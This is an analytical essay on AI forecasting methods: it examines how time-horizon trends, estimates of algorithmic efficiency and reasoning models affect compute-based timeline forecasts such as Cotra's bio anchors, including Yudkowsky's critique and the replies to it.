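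The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the recorded human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

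On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and people were better than models at scoring philosophical arguments.

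Two other comparisons raise the same doubt about tasks that are hard to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

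Horizons of very different lengths can still grow at similar rates, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam reports that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations, though that is only four months. The speedup is well established for programming and math, but no comparable series for judgment-heavy work goes back before 2024.

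### Faster capabilities and faster algorithms

Capabilities can improve faster without faster algorithmic progress, because developers can also raise scores by using more compute. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho assumes that index scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute used to grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 12-fold. If scores now rise 2.2 times as fast, as in the September update, effective compute would have to be growing about 240-fold a year (12^2.2).

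To explain the break, efficiency would have to grow about 60-fold if training compute still grows fourfold, or training compute would have to grow about 80-fold if efficiency still grows threefold. Training compute didn't grow nearly that fast, so it can't explain the break by itself.

But 60-fold isn't a sound estimate of algorithmic progress either. The calculation leaves out the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. It also assumes that doubling effective compute adds as many points for a reasoning model as for an ordinary one. If reasoning models gain more from each doubling, ordinary growth in compute explains part of the steeper slope. The first increases in reinforcement learning compute were also unusually productive, so part of the speedup may be temporary.

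### Direct estimates of efficiency since 2023

A more direct approach is to track how much training compute models need to reach a given score, as Aaron Scher did for MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold progress a year from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and applied the threshold method at every fifth point on the index. The table shows some of the results.

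| Score threshold | First model to reach it | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | March 2023 | 70 |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8.6 |
| 25 | July 2024 | 210 |
| 30 | December 2024 | 17 |
| 40 | January 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | February 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | August 2025 | 2.1 |

The median across all the thresholds is 16-fold a year. A geometric mean that gives more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted more is 57-fold. The 30,000-fold figure is partly due to Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week after Grok 3's release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with much less.

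Missing data also affect the low thresholds. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of these earlier. Starting from GPT-4's large amount of compute makes the later fall in compute look steeper than it was.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers reach a capability for the first time. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller models on its outputs, and rivals know that the capability is possible. A forecast of when new capabilities will appear depends on frontier progress, which Scher's method doesn't measure.

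In the comments, a critic argued that the results were too scattered to trust and that Grok 3 and one of Meta's Llama models were responsible for most of them. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim about those two models but still considered the method unreliable.

The critic also thought the estimate was too high because later models were more likely to have reasoning training. Scher replied that the same complaint could be made about an older study, in which later models were more likely to be transformers, and that such changes are what algorithmic progress means. The critic answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but no longer is when a model can use much more compute to answer. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous uses of AI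 because running a model often costs very little, and cites a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that are economically useful today.

Scher's comparison with the transformer is right for training compute but not for total cost. The switch to reasoning models can't explain all of the fast progress in Scher's data. A model first passed the thresholds of 35 and 40 on the day DeepSeek released R1. Those two trends therefore start with a reasoning model, and their fall in compute came after the switch.

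Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide similar evidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it with reasoning switched on. The base versions, which had only pre-training, were close in ability. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 40-fold a year even without reasoning, although the smaller model may have benefited from larger ones.

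Scher and the critic disagreed about method but made similar forecasts of how much less compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match the score of a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold.

Ho's list of estimates shows that a break in algorithmic progress itself is hard to find. The ranges in the table mix 80 percent intervals, 95 percent intervals, and spreads between estimates.

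| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, models with similar scores | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher's overall judgment | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's overall judgment, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

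The newer central estimates are mostly higher, but every range covers at least 2- to 40-fold progress a year. The rise from 3-fold to 10-fold could be due to a real speedup, the inclusion of some post-training, or noise.

Ho himself finds it hard to reconcile tenfold yearly progress with what developers have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two have fairly similar designs. Besides pointing to better data and scale-dependent gains, he suspects that developers' focus on benchmarks inflates the measured rate a little. He says only that progress may have sped up in recent years, because he doesn't know how fast it was before post-training became so important.

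## What the choice does to a forecast based on training compute

Cotra's 2020 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, is a good test of how much the treatment of breakthroughs affects a forecast based on training compute. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### The rate Cotra assumed

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its compute estimates on six comparisons with biology. Three assume a neural network that does roughly as much computing per second as a human brain. The median estimates for those three range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

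She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main inputs, as she admits in a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. She also noted their finding that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Her adviser Paul Christiano thought an older survey of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

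Cotra then lowered the rate, partly because researchers get quicker feedback on narrow benchmarks. She also pointed out that nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. Efficiency gains would have to carry over from image classifiers and language models. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of this adjustment, and some to adjust in the other direction.

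She gave each comparison its own halving time and limited how far algorithms could improve on their 2020 level.

| Basis of the estimate | Median compute needed in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Maximum improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 | 100-fold |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 1,000-fold |
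| Neural network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 100,000-fold |

(Short, medium and long refer to how long a model must work on a task before its developers can judge the result.)

At these rates, developers would take 20 years or more to reach any of the limits. If progress were threefold a year, they would have reached a 100-fold limit by 2024 and a 1,000-fold limit by about the end of 2026. A forecaster who updates Cotra's halving times but keeps her limits will therefore conclude that algorithmic progress has already run out for four of the six comparisons. Anyone who adds a tenfold gain for reasoning also has to decide whether it counts toward the limit or raises it.

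Cotra's halving times cover only incremental progress, not the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run "broadly feasible". Reasoning models don't fit well in either category. A tenfold gain equals about seven to 12 years of progress at her rates, which is too much to call incremental but small compared with the gap between an impossible training run and a feasible one.

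Some of that gain may already be part of Cotra's starting estimate. She explained in a comment on Yudkowsky's critique that the compute requirement for a given year assumes a large team of good researchers with an enormous budget and two to five years to work on the problem. The requirement for 2020 therefore already includes whatever such a team would have invented by 2025. That could cover reasoning models, since OpenAI released its first one in 2024.

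### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no halving time could fix the method. He wrote the piece as an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. When the foundation's character replies that the model already includes better algorithms, Yudkowsky answers that future developers will use a different approach that "eats computing power in a different way," rather than just doing the same kind of training with less compute.

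His historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated how much computing a human brain does and expected strong AI once computers could match it. AI programs of that time mostly had no separate training phase. Moravec could not have known that developers would later spend vastly more compute on training a system than on running it once, so he mistakenly based his forecast on the compute needed to run a system rather than to train it.

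Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's halving time against the past. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, he argued, two things should have been possible:

- matching GPT-2, from 2019, with only pre-transformer methods and about twice GPT-2's compute
- playing professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and eight to 16 times AlphaGo's compute

He was right that both multiples are too low. The transformer's gain alone was roughly tenfold, so matching GPT-2 without it would probably have taken about ten times the compute. But on Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, so being wrong by a factor of five moves the forecast date by only 15 months.

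The Go example is more damaging. Hernandez and Brown guessed that enlarging DQN, a game-playing network much newer than 2006, to match AlphaGo could take at least 1,000 times the compute. That is more than 60 times what Cotra's halving time implies, and an error of that size would move the date by more than three years. The methods of 2006 might not have reached AlphaGo's level at any size, in which case no multiple would describe the gap.

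So the strength of the objection depends on whether existing methods could reach the target at all. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3. Models have since improved well beyond that level while still using transformers, which is evidence against his view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their success doesn't show how far pre-training alone would have gone.

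Reasoning models partly fit his description, since they move compute from training to answering, roughly the reverse of the change Moravec missed. But the measured gain is far smaller, and it can be expressed as effective compute, at least on tests where ordinary models also improve with scale.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, suggested in the comments that Cotra's halving time is an average across tasks and that progress on some is much faster. Cotra thought good researchers probably could have matched GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more.

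Kokotajlo himself thought ordinary progress was probably slower than a doubling every two and a half years, with occasional breakthroughs bringing the average above that. He wanted to keep Cotra's framework and add a chance of a paradigm shift. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, because the rate between breakthroughs is then lower than the average rate.

Another exchange anticipated the work on scale-dependent gains. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable increase in compute. Mark Xu replied that more compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, after which the returns fall steeply. He suggested that new algorithms perform about as well as old ones at small scales and are mainly better because they keep improving at larger ones. Kosoy objected that nothing guarantees a smooth relationship between compute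 and performance across very different algorithms.

A commenter used data from chess programs to show that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the performance target. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute, but modern hardware would have cut the cost of the necessary computing by far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware was much more important for reaching 1995 performance. Software was much more important for reaching 2015 performance, because the old programs basically couldn't reach that level with more compute.

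Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that an algorithmic breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner, for reasons Cotra did not model. This protects the report from much of Yudkowsky's criticism, but it also means a breakthrough outside the trend is a reason to distrust the central date.

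### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra's original median was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In 2025, John Crox compared her inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Alexander discusses the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concludes that the main error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumptions imply 1.3-fold progress a year, while Epoch AI estimates threefold. Compute also grew slightly faster than she assumed, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

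In a rough calculation, the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress mattered much more than one missed breakthrough. Suppose the target is 12 orders of magnitude away, growth is constant and algorithmic progress has no limit. At 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from algorithms, reaching the target takes about 22 years. A single tenfold gain shortens that to about 20 years. Correcting only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, shortens the original 22 years to about 13.

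Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold progress a year was too low only partly because her source left out breakthroughs. Hernandez and Brown's trend implies 1.7-fold a year, and her downward adjustment explains just under a third of the gap between her rate and the language-model trend on a logarithmic scale. One gain of the transformer's size every nine years would explain about another third. Even without the transformer, the language-model trend would show about 2.3-fold progress a year, well above Cotra's rate.

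Alexander has a different explanation. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy target and that progress is up to ten times faster on hard ones. The evidence for the tenfold figure comes almost entirely from the highest accuracy in Erdil and Besiroglu's table, so the difficulty of the target probably isn't the whole explanation.

Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra treated the halving time as a fixed number when it should have been a range that could change over time. This seems to me the most useful criticism for a modeler.

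Such a range would have shown how much the date depended on this one input. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, the modeler's intuition determines the result. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions.

### Three treatments of reasoning models

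The effect of the choice is easiest to see with round numbers, which are illustrative and not estimates. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Suppose also that the target system needs a million times today's effective compute. The wait in years is

ln(1,000,000) / ln(12) ≈ 5.6

If reasoning models are already in the trend, that estimate needs no adjustment. If they add a one-off factor of 10 on top of the trend, the remaining gap shrinks to 100,000-fold and the wait is 4.6 years. If they instead raise algorithmic progress to ninefold a year, effective compute grows 36-fold a year and the wait is 3.9 years. The table also gives results for a nearer and a more distant target.

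| Treatment of reasoning models | Thousandfold target | Millionfold target | Trillionfold target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the trend | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.1 years |
| Separate one-off factor of 10 | 1.9 years | 4.6 years | 10.2 years |
| Progress rises to ninefold a year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |

The one-off gain shortens the wait for any target by about 11 months. The faster rate shortens it by about 31 percent, so it saves more time on distant targets. The two save the same amount of time for a target about 1,800 times today's effective compute. A forecast for the next two years therefore depends most on the size of the one-off gain, while for a forecast a decade ahead, the most important question is whether the faster rate since 2024 will last.

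The 4.6-year figure probably counts a little progress twice. If the threefold annual rate already includes one tenfold breakthrough every nine years, progress between breakthroughs is about 2.3-fold a year. A forecaster who adds the reasoning gain separately and uses this lower rate afterward gets 5.2 years, only about five months less than if the trend already included the reasoning gain.

The starting point can also cause double counting. A forecaster who infers today's effective compute from the best models' scores has already included the jump, because those are reasoning models. The separate factor of 10 makes sense only if the starting figure comes from training compute and an older efficiency trend that excludes reasoning.

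All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues' interval for that rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, reaching the millionfold target would take 7.8 years at the low end of the interval and 2.5 years at the high end.

### If compute growth slows

The calculation assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. If gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress slows whenever compute growth does. MIT FutureTech attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains up to the 2025 frontier to scale-dependent innovations.

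Suppose compute only doubles each year instead of quadrupling. If algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, the wait for the millionfold target rises from 5.6 to 7.7 years. If all algorithmic progress comes from scale, its growth rate halves along with that of compute, and the wait doubles to 11.1 years. The actual wait would probably fall between these two figures, since better data and training methods also help at a fixed scale. A slowdown in compute could delay the target by more than any of the three treatments of reasoning would bring it forward.

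### How newer models handle it

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, also uses effective compute. Its appendix calls this an approximate way to include algorithmic progress and cites halving times of 16, nine and eight months from the studies of image recognition and language models. The modelers call the concept a simplification that leaves out many important features of algorithmic progress.

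The choice among those halving times affects the forecast more than a one-off gain from reasoning does. If compute grows fourfold a year, the millionfold target is 7.2, 6.0 or 5.7 years away, depending on the halving time, a spread of about a year and a half. All three halving times come from data that predate reasoning models.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, expresses AI's effect on research as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues criticize it for assuming smooth gains. If most past gains came from scaling up a few inventions, speeding up research may not speed up algorithmic progress in proportion, especially if compute grows more slowly.

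The group behind that scenario has since published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes Cotra's approach as converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute. The group also considers extrapolating AI companies' revenue, but prefers to extrapolate capabilities because nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

Once the data include reasoning models, a trend in capabilities needs no separate allowance for the jump they brought, but the forecaster still has to choose a growth rate. The AI Futures team has guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Going from the five-hour horizon of early 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours would take 2.9 years at METR's original growth rate and 1.5 years at the rate measured since 2024, which is tenfold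 a year.
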